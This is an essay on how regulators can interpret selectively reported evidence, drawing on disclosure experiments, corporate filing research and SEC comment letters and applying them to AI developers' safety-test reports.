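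In the versions with three balls to show, most senders roughly followed the theory, 58% when N was 10 and 71% when it was 50. Another 9% and 17%, respectively, showed their best balls when the urn was red but often showed their worst when it was yellow, although better balls would have earned them more. Farina and colleagues call these senders "deception averse". When N was 10, they earned an average of 32 points a round, compared with 60 for the senders who followed the theory. The remaining senders fitted neither description very well.

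It's unclear how much of this restraint a company would show. The students acted alone, and 100 points were worth only $1.20 to a sender. Several people, including lawyers, work on a company's reply to a regulator, and a bad impression can cost the company far more money. The senders also knew the colour of the urn, so they knew when a good-looking message would mislead. A developer usually doesn't know for sure whether its model is safe, and people who believe it is can pick the best results without feeling that they are misleading anyone.

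### Readers who were too optimistic

Readers understood that senders were selecting which balls to show. Those who saw a single A put the chance of a red urn at 82% on average when it was the sender's only ball, and at 64% when the sender had 50 to choose from. The right answer in the second case would have been about 50% if every sender had picked the best ball, but it was somewhat higher because some did not.

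Overall, readers' estimates were 5 to 12 points too high out of 100 in all six versions. Readers overestimated by 10 to 15 points when a sender with no spare balls showed nothing, and by 5 to 12 points when a sender with spare balls filled all the space. Farina and colleagues consider these errors similar in size, but selection added more to the total error because readers encountered it much more often than silence.

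They also show that both errors can follow from one simple assumption, that some readers take what they see at face value and infer nothing from what they don't see. Such readers will judge too generously both when they see no evidence and when they see selected evidence.

The participants were students guessing the colour of an urn, with complete information about how the game worked. Regulators have more expertise and time, but much less information about the pool.

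### When the best of many tells the reader more

Passes and letter grades have a maximum, and with enough tests every developer reaches it. Scores with no maximum can behave differently. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares the highest scores from a large pool with the same number of scores picked at random. In its simplest case, each score is the true quality plus a random error, and the reader knows how large the pool was.

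If errors follow a bell curve, the best of several scores can be more informative than one chosen at random. Suppose a safety test's errors have a standard deviation, or typical size, of 5 points. The best of ten scores is about 7.7 points too high on average, but it varies around that average by only about 2.9 points. A regulator that knows the developer picked from ten scores can subtract 7.7 points and get a more accurate estimate than a random score would give. Seeing all ten scores would be better still, since their average has a typical error of about 1.6 points.

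The result reverses if the errors have a long tail of very lucky scores. With errors that follow an exponential distribution, again with a standard deviation of 5, the best of ten varies by about 6.2 points, so the reader learns less from it than from a random score. The best score is more informative when very lucky scores are rare enough, because the highest scores then bunch together and the reader can predict how inflated they are.

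The effect of a larger pool also depends on how the errors are distributed. With bell-curve errors, the reader's estimate approaches perfect accuracy as the pool grows. With errors from the logistic distribution, which has slightly heavier tails, the estimate keeps improving, but towards a limit short of perfect accuracy. With exponential errors, the estimate keeps getting worse as the pool grows.

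Di Tillio and colleagues apply this to exams. In the French agrégation, which selects teachers, candidates draw two subjects and choose the one they prefer. Examiners may learn more or less from this choice than from a random subject, depending on how candidates' performance varies from one subject to the next.

An evaluator can sometimes gain by refusing to read more than one result. If the sender can run tests easily and the errors have a thin enough tail, the sender runs a great many tests to find an impressive result. The evaluator then gets a very informative result without having to read the others.

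Relying on this would be risky for an AI regulator. Many safety results are passes, failures or percentages close to 100, so the ceiling is a problem. A measure such as the number of hours testers needed to break a safeguard has no obvious ceiling, but it could easily have a long tail, because testers sometimes miss an easy attack for days.

*Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017), an earlier paper by the same economists, models experiments where every result is one of two outcomes. In this model, selective reporting hurts an evaluator who needs strong evidence before approving a treatment, and such cases are the closest to AI regulation. A researcher's power to manipulate an experiment can also hurt both the researcher and the evaluator.

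The same thing can happen in the running example if the regulator clears a model only when it is at least 80% sure that the safeguards are good. If the regulator chose the three tests itself, it would clear 51% of well-safeguarded models and 6% of poorly safeguarded ones. If developers choose which three results to report, the regulator is never more than 55% sure, so it clears no models. Developers with well-safeguarded models would then be better off if they could give up the choice.

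### When the regulator doesn't know how many tests there were

So far the reader has always known N, as in the urn experiment, but regulators often don't. Suppose the regulator in the running example sees three passes and thinks the developer is equally likely to have run three tests or ten. It should then be 63% confident that the safeguards are good. If it knew N, it should be 89% confident for three tests and 55% for ten. A developer that ran only three tests and passed them all therefore gets too little credit, while one that picked its results from ten gets too much.

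The bell-curve example is just as sensitive. If the regulator assumes that the developer picked the best of ten scores when it actually picked the best of 100, the regulator subtracts only 7.7 points from a score that is about 12.5 points too high on average. It then overestimates the model's safety by almost 5 points.

Farina and colleagues extend their theory to a reader who doesn't know N. Their main predictions about selection still hold in a simple case with two kinds of result and room to report only one.

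*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) shows how much can depend on whether the reader knows how many experiments the sender could run. In its model, the sender runs one experiment publicly, can then run more in private, and can show as many or as few of the private results as it likes. If the reader knows the maximum number of private experiments, the sender can prove that it is hiding nothing by running that many and showing every result. Some of these experiments can be completely uninformative, since they only need to use up the allowance. If the reader doesn't know the maximum, the sender can't prove this, and the reader may discount even an honest report.

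Suspicion of private experiments matters more when the sender could gain more from running one. In one of the paper's examples, the sender's reward rises when the reader is at least one-third sure of good news, and rises again at two-thirds. If the public result leaves the reader 50% sure, the sender could privately run a decisive experiment and report it only if it came out well. If the reader is already 75% sure, the sender has the highest reward and no reason to run another experiment. By the same logic, an AI regulator has more reason to worry about private tests when a developer's known results have earned it only limited approval.

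In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They found that an unstated policy let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions privately in the month before releasing its Llama 4 models.

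If all 27 versions had been equally good and their scores had differed only by random errors that followed a bell curve, the best score would have been about two standard deviations too high on average. But the versions presumably differed in quality, so part of a high score can reflect real quality, and a company that tests 27 versions and releases the best one gives its users a better model. According to Singh and colleagues, however, nothing guaranteed that the version on the leaderboard was the one customers could use.

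Several of these researchers work for Cohere, which competes with Meta and has its own models on the leaderboard. They learned about the private testing in talks with the organisers, after asking in November 2024 why users were seeing one of Cohere's models less often than rival models.

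## Do readers allow for what an answer leaves out?

The theory of disclosure mostly assumes that readers reason correctly about what they don't see. Economists have tested this assumption by paying people to play short disclosure games. On average, readers are suspicious of missing information, but less than they should be.

### Silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, turned the simplest unravelling argument into a game. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and either showed it to a reader or stayed silent. The reader then guessed the number. Senders earned more for high guesses and readers earned more for accurate ones. In theory, every sender with a 2 or more shows it, so silence means a 1.

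In the experiment, senders showed high numbers and hid low ones. Senders who expected readers to guess high when shown no number hid more, and senders' expectations were accurate on average. Many readers did guess too high, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback.

Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, ran nearly the same game with 60 undergraduates at the University of Maryland, half of them senders and half readers. The students played 50 rounds with changing partners and learned their results only at the end. Senders showed their number 95% of the time when it was a 5, 29% when it was a 2 and 6% when it was a 1. When senders stayed silent, readers guessed 2.25 on average, while the hidden numbers averaged 1.79.

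An error of less than half a point is enough to stop unravelling. If readers guess 2.25 when a sender is silent, a sender with a 2 gains by hiding it. If they guessed 1.79 instead, that sender would do better to show the 2, and only senders with a 1 would stay silent.

In the last 20 rounds, Farina and Leccese also asked readers how likely they thought each hidden number was. These answers implied an average of 1.99, closer to the truth than the readers' own guesses. Some readers may therefore have understood silence better than their guesses suggested. A regulator might benefit from having staff write down what they think a missing result was before deciding anything.

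Senders may withhold information even when readers aren't naive. In a 2015 experiment by Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, which Farina and Leccese cite, a computer played the reader, and senders still didn't reveal everything. Some developers might likewise withhold results from a perfectly sceptical regulator, even though silence would hurt them more than disclosing the truth.

### Complexity and vagueness

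Banning omissions might not solve the problem, because developers could still make their reports hard to understand. In *Complex Disclosure* (2022), Jin, Luca and Martin required senders to report their information truthfully but let them choose how complex to make the report. Senders chose complex reports more than half the time, and they benefited because readers made systematic mistakes in interpreting them.

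The three economists suggest two explanations. Readers may not have realised that senders were using complexity on purpose, or they may have overestimated their own ability to work through it.

These explanations call for different remedies. If officials don't see the developer's motive for complexity, they can learn to treat needless complexity like silence, since a developer with a good result usually wants people to understand it. But they would have to know that a simpler answer was possible, and some AI evaluations are complicated for good reasons. If officials are overconfident, suspicion won't help much, and they need a second analyst to redo the calculation.

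Li and Schipper (2020) and Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) each ran an experiment that allowed vague answers. Farina and Leccese list both among the studies in which unravelling was incomplete.

Vague answers can mislead a trusting reader. Suppose safety scores from 1 to 5 are equally likely, and every developer truthfully reports that its score is "at least" its true score. A sceptical regulator, which assumes the lowest score the words allow, gets every score right. A regulator that takes the words at face value averages all the scores they allow, so it reads "at least 2" as 3.5 and "at least 3" as 4. It still ranks the developers correctly, but it expects an average score of 4 when the true average is 3.

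### Several facts at once

Most answers to a regulator cover more than one fact. This could make readers more alert to omissions, because a blank next to a good result looks deliberate. Farina and Leccese tested this with another 60 students. Each sender now had two secret numbers and could show both, one or neither, and the reader guessed each number separately.

Senders revealed more bad news when they had two numbers. They showed 1s and 2s in 33% of cases, compared with 17% when they had only one. In 37% of rounds they showed one number and hid the other, which was usually the lower.

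| | One number, hidden | Two numbers, both hidden | Two numbers, one hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| What senders expected readers to guess | 1.98 | 1.97 | 1.75 |
| What readers guessed | 2.25 | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| What the hidden numbers averaged | 1.79 | 1.91 | 1.83 |

Senders wrongly expected readers to be most suspicious of a number hidden beside a visible one. Readers guessed higher with two numbers than with one, and a visible number beside the hidden one made hardly any difference. They seem to have treated the two numbers as unrelated, and even thought it fairly likely that the hidden number was higher than the visible one.

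Senders with low numbers revealed more than was good for them because they feared scepticism that readers didn't have. This is mildly encouraging for a new regulator, since companies may also overestimate how carefully it reads. But these senders never found out how readers had guessed. A company that deals with the same regulator for years will learn what it can safely leave out, so the benefit probably wouldn't last.

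Competition between senders had a similar effect in an experiment by Sheth (2021), which Farina and Leccese describe. Each reader saw what two rival senders had chosen to show, and senders hid less than they did without a rival. The senders expected readers to deal more often with whoever revealed more, but not to become more sceptical. Customers can take their business to another AI developer if they get to see the answers, but a regulator can't.

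### Unwelcome conclusions

The readers in these games only wanted to guess correctly, so they had no reason to prefer one number to another. Hagenbach and Saucet (2024), in *Motivated Skepticism*, studied readers who preferred some answers to others, and found that they were less sceptical when scepticism led to a conclusion they didn't want.

Regulators can be in this position too. An official who approved a model last year would rather not conclude that its developer hid a failed test. A government that wants AI companies to invest in its country may not welcome bad news about one of them. A regulator could reduce this problem by having someone who had no part in the earlier decision review the developer's new answers.

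### A market for AI systems

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, recruited 330 people online for an experiment about AI systems rather than secret numbers. In each of 30 rounds, participants either judged a skin image, loan application or hotel review themselves or delegated the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned £0.10 for each correct decision.

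Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Each system had an accuracy score and a data-quality score, which represented how well it would work outside its tests. Good systems scored high on both. Bad systems always scored low on data quality, but a third scored high on accuracy.

Some participants saw no scores, and others saw only the accuracy score. The number of bad systems also varied between groups. In the table, the two middle columns follow from the set-up, and the last column gives the measured effect of showing the accuracy score.

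| Bad systems among the ten | Chance of a correct decision from a random system | Chance of a correct decision from a system with a high accuracy score | Extra correct decisions per ten rounds when participants saw accuracy scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |

The accuracy score improved participants' results by helping them choose better systems when they delegated, but it didn't change how often they delegated. With nine bad systems, though, even a high accuracy score usually belonged to a bad one, and most people would have done better deciding for themselves. Erlei and colleagues assumed, from earlier studies, that people working alone get these tasks right about 55% of the time.

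Another 30 participants faced nine bad systems but saw both scores, so they could always identify the good one. They made about three more correct decisions per ten rounds than people who saw no scores. They delegated only 58% of their decisions, although the good system was right 90% of the time. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI may explain this.

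This experiment measured how well people use the information they have. It didn't measure whether they are suspicious of missing information, because the researchers decided which scores to show and treated every system alike. Participants therefore couldn't learn anything about a particular system from the absence of a data-quality score.

With six bad systems, a high accuracy score in the experiment meant a 67% chance that the system was good. But if sellers could choose what to show, those with good systems would have every reason to show their data quality too. A system whose seller showed only a high accuracy score would then almost certainly be bad. The experiments on silence suggest that many readers would miss this.

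The results therefore support mandatory labels more than labels that developers choose themselves. Even an incomplete label helped people avoid bad systems, though it clearly increased their number of correct decisions only when there were enough good systems. Erlei and colleagues recommend enforceable minimum standards, with fixed formats that make selective reporting harder.

### Would regulators do better?

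Students and online workers in short games have little reason to think hard. In Farina and Leccese's experiment, the sender earned about 43 cents more from a guess of 3 than from a guess of 1. A regulator's staff know the subject, can spend weeks on an answer and may remember what the same company wrote last year.

Officials can also request a missing result, which is probably their biggest advantage, since a reader in Farina and Leccese's game who saw one number and a blank had to guess. But officials have to notice the blank first, and the readers in the game inferred little from blanks they could see. There is no blank at all when senders fill the space with favourable results, as they did in the urn experiment.

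Regulators may also be short of time. An office with 30 long replies and a few technical staff may give each test result no more attention than a student gives a number on a screen. Complex answers would then be a particular problem, because even patient readers make mistakes with them.

Few experiments have tested how professionals read selective answers. The closest studies that Erlei and colleagues cite examine doctors using AI. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists made better decisions when the AI's advice was certain but failed to adjust properly when it was uncertain. Reverberi and colleagues found that endoscopists combined AI advice with their own judgement quite rationally. Both groups of doctors worked with systems of verified quality, and nobody selected favourable results to show them. Expertise may help people weigh evidence but not help them notice that someone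 has selected it.

The evidence on feedback is better. When Jin and colleagues told players the outcome of each round, senders gradually revealed more. When players also switched between the two roles, senders revealed nearly everything. Farina and Leccese note that Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989) and King and Wallin (1991) also found that senders hid less as players learned. Outside the laboratory, Bourveau, Breuer and Stoumbos (2020) found that learning increased disclosure in the streetcar industry of the 1890s.

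However, regulators rarely get feedback this good. A reader in the laboratory can find out what silence meant as soon as the round ends, while a regulator may find out years later, after a leak or an accident, or never. Feedback also has to be about what the reader needs to learn. Participants in the AI market learned after every round whether their decision was correct, but the systems changed each time, and participants' estimates of how many systems were bad hardly improved over 30 rounds.

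A regulator could give its staff some useful feedback by obtaining a developer's full records in a few cases and showing them what the developer's earlier answers had left out. It could also hire people who used to write such answers for companies. They have experience choosing what to report, although they may be reluctant to think badly of former colleagues.

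## How do companies frame the facts in their public filings?

Researchers who study company filings get much better feedback than AI regulators do. Listed companies publish regular accounts, so researchers can compare what managers wrote about one year with how the company did in the next. Managers also resemble AI developers more closely than students in laboratory experiments do, because managers have a lot of money at stake, lawyers to help them, and readers whose job is to question what they write.

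Filings separate facts from framing fairly well. Auditors check the figures in the financial statements, but managers choose most of the words around them. Narrative text makes up roughly 80% of annual reports, according to *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, and *Notes Readability and Discretionary Accruals* points out that the section where managers discuss the year's results is unaudited. Two companies with the same profit can therefore describe it quite differently, and later accounts help show which description was more accurate.

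A company's later accounts don't show what its managers knew at the time of an earlier report. If profits collapse in June, the managers who wrote a cheerful report in February may or may not have expected it.

### Hard-to-read reports

Li (2008), in *Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence*, tested whether companies write less clearly after a bad year. Li measured the length of each report and its Fog index, which estimates how many years of education someone needs to understand a text on first reading:

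Fog = 0.4 × (words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

Li's 2006 draft covers 55,719 annual reports that US companies filed between 1994 and 2004. Their average readability score was 19.4, where 18 or more counts as unreadable. Editorials in the Wall Street Journal averaged 15.2. The median score for annual reports fell after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, adopted plain-English rules for share offerings in 1998, but after 2002 it rose above its old level.

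After Li allowed for differences such as company size and industry, loss-making companies scored only 0.16 higher than profitable ones, equivalent to about two extra words in every five sentences. Their reports were also about 20% longer, which adds more than 4,000 words to a report of median length. Li considered both differences small. Anyone can see a loss in the accounts, so unclear writing does little to hide it.

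Hard-to-read writing could help hide how a company will perform in the future. Among profitable companies, Li found that profits were shorter-lived when the report was harder to read. About 5 cents less of each extra dollar of profit carried over into the following year at companies with a fairly foggy report (a Fog score of 20.2) than at those with a fairly clear one (18.4). Accruals, the part of profit that rests on accounting estimates rather than cash, were about as strong a sign that profits would not last.

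Li found little evidence that companies used hard-to-read prose to hide lasting losses. A report's readability also didn't predict the company's share price over the next four years, so if managers were trying to fool investors, they don't seem to have succeeded.

Li also couldn't prove that managers wrote foggy reports on purpose, because short-lived profits may be harder to explain. Li did find that the link between foggy reports and short-lived profits was stronger among managers with many unexercised stock options, who had more to gain from a high share price. That makes a deliberate choice more likely, but companies that hand out a lot of options may differ from others in ways that Li didn't measure.

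In *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, Bushee, Gow and Taylor (2018) objected that complex language can also convey complex information. They studied earnings calls, in which managers present the quarter's results and then take questions, mostly from analysts who follow the company for investors. Analysts have little reason to be obscure, so they used the complexity of the analysts' language as a benchmark for the managers'. Suppose managers at a chip maker and a supermarket chain use equally complex language. If the chip maker's analysts do too, but the supermarket's analysts speak plainly, only the supermarket's managers seem to be obscuring something.

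Arnold (2018), in a summary with the same title, reports that the study covered 60,172 calls between 2002 and 2011. The informative part of the complexity in managers' language was associated with a smaller information gap between managers and investors, and the obscuring part with a larger one. The obscuring part accounted for a fall of up to 12% in liquidity, which is how easily investors can trade a share without moving its price. Companies that were doing badly generally used both kinds of complexity.

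An AI regulator could borrow this method by comparing a developer's account of a test with independent evaluators' accounts of similar tests. Analysts' language is an imperfect benchmark, since analysts who have followed a company for years may pick up its jargon.

### Tone and headlines

A company's press release may sound positive because the company has good news. *Tone Management* (Huang, Teoh and Zhang, 2014) therefore estimated how positive each company's earnings press release should sound, given its performance, risk and complexity, and treated any positivity beyond that as abnormal. Abnormally positive releases tended to precede lower earnings and cash flows, but investors reacted to them favourably.

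Good news that managers knew about but that wasn't yet in the accounts can't easily explain their cheerful tone, because later earnings should then have been higher. The managers may still have been sincere but wrong about their company.

Positive language can also be good evidence that a company is doing well. Li found that when profitable companies used more positive words relative to negative ones, their profits lasted longer. An AI regulator that judged developers by counting their optimistic adjectives would therefore risk penalising those with safe models. It would need to check whether the language was more positive than the test results justified.

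Managers can also choose which true number to put in a headline. The American Accounting Association describes a study of earnings press releases by Huang, Nekrasov and Teoh. Some companies put an impressive figure in the headline, while others only announced that their results were out. Investors overreacted to the figures in headlines and didn't fully allow for managers' incentive to highlight temporarily good performance. They could have read the rest of the release, so emphasis can mislead even readers who have money at stake and access to the other facts.

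### Bad news that comes late, or never

Managers who can't hide bad news for ever may still delay announcing it. Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, looked for signs of this delay in share prices. Suppose a manager learns of three setbacks, each of which lowers the company's value by 2%, and announces nothing until the third. The share price then falls by about 6% at once. If the manager announces good news of similar size as it arrives, each piece raises the price by only 2%. So if managers delay bad news, it should move prices more than good news does.

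Kothari and colleagues found that investors react more to bad news than to good news, and concluded that managers, on average, delay bad news. The bad news included dividend cuts and managers' revisions of their own forecasts, according to *The Effect of News*, a review of their paper. But investors might also react more to bad news because they find it easier to believe, as managers have little reason to invent it.

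Researchers can't observe what managers privately know, and earlier studies disagreed about whether managers usually withhold bad news. *Do managers disclose or withhold bad news?* (2019) uses short interest as an indirect sign of bad news. Short interest is the number of shares that investors have borrowed and sold in the hope that the price will fall, and an unusually high number suggests that somebody has found signs of trouble. Companies with unusually high short interest disclosed less bad news than others. This tendency was weaker where lawsuits were a bigger risk and stronger where managers had more reason to support the share price.

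Both methods miss bad news that nobody outside the company ever discovers. Kothari and colleagues could measure a fall in price only once the news was out, and short sellers bet only on problems they suspect. In these data, a company that permanently hid a problem looks the same as one that never had it. The studies may therefore understate how much companies hide, though the size of any understatement is unknown.

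In finance, most serious problems eventually affect profits. But a failed safety test on an AI model might never appear in anything the developer publishes, especially if a newer model replaces the old one a few months later.

### Questions that managers don't answer

Earnings calls are probably the closest public match to a regulator's technical questions, because analysts know the business and ask for particular facts, though executives don't always provide them. *What Executives Are Really Saying When They Dodge Questions* (Overfelt, 2021) gives an example from January 2021, when a journalist asked a Delta Air Lines executive how many passengers the company had banned in the previous week for breaking its mask rule. He answered, "A number. Not a huge number, but a number."

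Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2019), in *Non-answers during conference calls*, wrote a program to find explicit non-answers in about 2 million exchanges from 2002 to 2015. First, online workers marked the non-answers in 1,796 replies, and research assistants settled any disagreements. The researchers used 1,296 of these replies to compile patterns of telltale phrases, such as "we do not disclose" and "I do not know". They then tried the patterns on the other 500. The rates they report imply these counts:

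| | Program flagged the reply | Program did not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| 71 real non-answers | 56 | 15 |
| 429 other replies | 39 | 390 |

The program classified 89% of the replies correctly, but it would have scored 86% by flagging nothing. It found 79% of the non-answers, and 41% of its flags were false alarms. It missed "We are not at liberty to share that right now" because its patterns didn't include "share" as a word for disclosing. It also wrongly flagged an executive who said "I don't know if you want to" when inviting a colleague to answer.

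In the full set, the program flagged about 11% of replies, or three to four per call, though the error rates make this a rough figure. Managers refused to answer in 8.2% of replies, claimed to be unable to in 3.6%, and offered to discuss the matter after the call in 0.2%. The overall rate was stable over the years, and industry averages ranged only from 9% to 13%.

Questions that named a product or another organisation were about 6.5 percentage points more likely to get a non-answer than other questions on the same call. The gap was slightly larger where competition was stronger. Managers were also less willing to answer questions about future performance, especially when their company was about to raise money and faced a higher risk of lawsuits.

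In a later version of the paper, Gow and colleagues found more non-answers when analysts asked questions that were negative, uncertain or complex, or that requested more detail. Overfelt gives a four-part question as an example of a complex one. Analysts may ask complicated questions about matters that are hard to discuss however the question is worded, so the wording may not be the cause of the non-answers.

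*Does Silence Speak?* (Hollander, Pronk and Roelofsen, 2010) found strong support for the assumption that investors interpret silence as bad news. But managers still refuse to answer questions, particularly when an answer would help competitors. This fits theories in which disclosure is costly better than simple unravelling.

A regulator usually gets written replies that a company has had weeks to prepare. These probably contain fewer outright refusals than a live call does, and more answers to a slightly different question than the one asked. Gow and colleagues' program can't detect that kind of evasion. When someone asked the head of Adobe why its traditional software cost more in Australia, he kept talking about the importance of another product and used none of the phrases the program looks for.

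### Can language models spot an evasive answer?

A language model can compare a reply with the question, so it is more likely to detect a change of subject. *EvasionBench* (Ma, Lin and Yang, 2026) tested this on 1,000 exchanges from earnings calls. Human experts had labeled a third of the replies direct, a third partly evasive and a third fully evasive. The researchers trained a small model, Eva-4B, for the task and compared it with general-purpose models.

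The table gives F1 scores out of 100. For each category, the score combines the share of replies in that category that a model labels correctly with the share of its uses of that label that are correct.

| Type of reply | Eva-4B | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully evasive | 92.4 | 91.0 | 91.5 | 91.2 |
| Partly evasive | 80.1 | 78.3 | 79.3 | 76.1 |
| Direct | 82.2 | 84.6 | 82.4 | 75.4 |
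| Average of the three | 84.9 | 84.6 | 84.4 | 80.9 |

All four models were good at spotting full evasion but had more trouble telling direct answers from partly evasive ones. People also had trouble with partly evasive answers. When a second person labelled 100 of the exchanges, the two sets of labels matched on 89, and ten of the 11 disagreements involved that category. Newer models may do better, but the right label is sometimes debatable.

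Eva-4B's most common mistake was to label a direct answer partly evasive, typically because the manager had hedged it. One manager, asked whether an event was still likely, answered "We do expect it to occur soon", and the model labeled this as evasion. An AI developer that was honest about its uncertainty could be mislabeled in the same way. A larger share of the flagged answers would also be false alarms wherever direct answers were more common than in this evenly balanced test.

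A regulator's results would also depend on which model it used. Ma and colleagues had three models classify 3,645 exchanges that two of them had initially labeled differently. Claude Opus 4.5 labeled 53% of the replies direct, while GPT-5.2 labeled 57% of them partly evasive.

A more basic problem is that a direct answer can still be selectively framed. A developer that reports a true average refusal rate of 98% gives the kind of figure a regulator would ask for, so a detector should label the reply direct, even if the average hides a poor result in one category.

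*Lie to me* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested whether evasive answers on 1,039 earnings calls predicted trouble. After 212 of the calls, the company notified the SEC within about two years that it would file a report late. For up to eight exchanges per call, a language model answered 45 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the manager gave a number or refused to answer.

The checklist barely helped predict late filings. Given one call that preceded a late filing and one that didn't, a score based on the checklist ranked them correctly 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 71% for the length of the call alone.

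Another model, which analysed recordings of the same calls, ranked them correctly 90% of the time in its main run and 85% on average over three runs. Chen and Zhang conclude that managers' delivery reveals evasiveness that their words don't. When they swapped recordings between calls, the model did no better than chance, so it must be using something in the individual recordings. But that could include anything that distinguishes troubled companies, such as sound quality, and a company can file late without having been evasive. A regulator with only written replies would also have no recordings to analyse.

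### What companies file about AI

US listed companies report significant events between their regular reports on a form called the 8-K, within four business days. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) collected 7,856 of these filings about AI from 1,741 companies, covering November 2022 to September 2025, in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, a policy brief from the Social Science Research Council.

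The researchers used a language model, GPT-5 nano, to sort the filings by tone. Of the 7,440 filings with enough text, about two-thirds were positive, 18% were negative and 15% were neutral. The filings rarely mentioned AI risks or safeguards.

These figures are weaker evidence of framing than the studies of tone in earnings releases. A filing that announces a new partnership will sound positive even if the company writes it honestly, and Strauss and colleagues didn't estimate how positive the filings should have been. Readers also can't tell from the filings how many AI failures went unreported.

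The form may also discourage companies from reporting bad news. It had no item for AI incidents, so a company had to decide whether a failure was important enough to report and where to put it. Most filings about AI's effects were under a voluntary catch-all heading. Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to add a dedicated item for AI incidents, like the one it created for cybersecurity incidents in 2023.

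The largest developers hardly appear in the data. Over almost three years, Amazon made 14 of the filings, Meta 12, Nvidia 11 and Microsoft 10. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies at the time, so they didn't have to file.

Annual reports mention AI risks more often. Strauss and colleagues cite an analysis by the software company Arize AI, which found that 56% of the 500 largest US companies listed AI as a risk factor in their latest reports. But many of these warnings are boilerplate. For instance, "Our AI systems may produce errors" would be true of any company that uses AI, so investors learn nothing specific about the company from it.

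## How do companies answer regulators who question them directly?

A company that receives a comment letter from the SEC has to keep replying until the agency's staff are satisfied, whereas a manager on an earnings call can refuse to answer a question. The SEC later publishes both sides of the correspondence, so researchers can read each question next to its answer and see what the company changed afterwards.

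### How comment letters work

SEC staff must review every reporting company's filings at least once every three years, according to the SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019). If something seems unclear or in conflict with the rules, they may write to ask the company to explain a figure, add information or correct the filing. The company usually answers each comment in a letter, and the staff either accept its explanation or write again.

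The staff reviewed about 3,400 companies in the year to September 2024, and only about a quarter of those reviews led to a letter, according to Deloitte's *On the Radar*. Deloitte's *1.4 Comment Letters per Review and Days to Complete a Review* reports that between 2019 and 2023, over 90% of exchanges ended after one or two letters from the staff, and the average review took 48 days. Deloitte thinks phone calls from the staff may help settle matters quickly. The published letters presumably leave out much of what companies say on those calls.

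A company may give a different answer when regulators send a second letter. In 2010 the staff wanted the pharmacy chain Walgreen Co. to publish the performance targets in its long-term incentive plan. The company argued that the targets were immaterial, or that readers might mistake them for forecasts. When the staff disagreed, the company argued that publishing them would cause "significant competitive harm". Both arguments could be true, since a rival may care about a number that investors can ignore. But the staff might never have learned of the competitive concern if they had accepted the first answer.

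The SEC has published these letters since May 2005. The SEC (2011) announced that from 2012 it would cut the minimum wait after a review before publishing them from 45 days to 20 business days. But *Corp Fin's Disclosure Review Program* (Dunshee, 2026) reports that publication was about five months behind in March 2026, partly because staff have to remove personal details such as bank account numbers. This delay makes recent totals misleading. *Corp Fin Comment Trends* (Jenkins, 2026) gives 975 exchanges about regular reports for 2024 and only 423 for 2025, but many of the 2025 letters were not yet public.

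### Do clear answers get better results?

*The Readability of Company Responses to SEC Comment Letters* (Cassell, Cunningham and Lisic, 2019, CLS Blue Sky Blog) compares the readability of companies' replies with the outcomes of the SEC's reviews, using the Fog index and two similar measures. When a reply was harder to read, the SEC took longer to respond and the company was more likely to restate its accounts or amend its filing. An earlier draft also linked readable replies to fewer rounds of comments (abstract in Romanek, 2015, *Corp Fin Comments*).

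In Li's study of annual reports, unclear writing was hard to separate from a complicated subject. This is easier with comment letters, because the SEC's question is on record. Cassell and colleagues could adjust for the number of comments and for the readability of both the SEC's letter and the annual report it asked about.

Even so, the result has at least two possible explanations. A muddled reply may confuse the staff and lead them to look more closely. Or companies with real errors in their accounts may be more likely to write muddled replies, because they have something awkward to explain or want to obscure it. Cassell and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out deliberate obscurity.

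On either explanation, there is little sign that obscure replies helped companies. In the laboratory, senders benefited from making their reports complex, but their readers, unlike SEC staff, couldn't write back to ask what a sentence meant.

A clear reply may still leave out something important. A short, well-written half-truth would score very well on the Fog index. If staff close reviews faster when they find a reply easy to follow, the half-truth might pass review sooner than an honest but clumsy account.

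Who writes the reply may also matter. In a preliminary draft, *Individual Lawyers, the SEC Revolving Door, and Comment Letters*, Shen and Tan (2018) studied 2,288 exchanges in which companies used outside lawyers. About 7.6% involved a lawyer who had worked for the SEC. These exchanges involved more negotiation and led to fewer amended filings than similar exchanges without such a lawyer.

Shen and Tan conclude that former SEC lawyers use their influence to reduce compliance. But these lawyers may simply be better at recognising which comments are mistaken or which ones the staff won't insist on. If the lawyers had helped their clients hide serious errors, one might expect those clients to have more restatements or lawsuits. They didn't over the next two years, though that may be too short a period to tell.

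### What changes after a comment letter

Comment letters seem to improve what companies disclose. Shen and Tan cite Bozanic, Dietrich and Johnson (2017) for this finding, and Brown and colleagues for evidence that a letter to one company also affects what others disclose. *Regulatory Oversight of Financial Reporting* (Johnston and Petacchi, 2017) reports that more than 17% of cases led immediately to amended filings.

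However, Johnston and Petacchi found no increase in voluntary disclosure afterwards. Companies seem to have corrected what the staff asked about without becoming more forthcoming. An AI regulator might similarly get a missing test result by asking for it, but it shouldn't expect the developer to volunteer others.

These studies also can't show how often a company satisfied the staff with an incomplete answer, because if the staff didn't notice the omission, the correspondence ends as it would after a full answer.

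### Checking banks' answers against their losses

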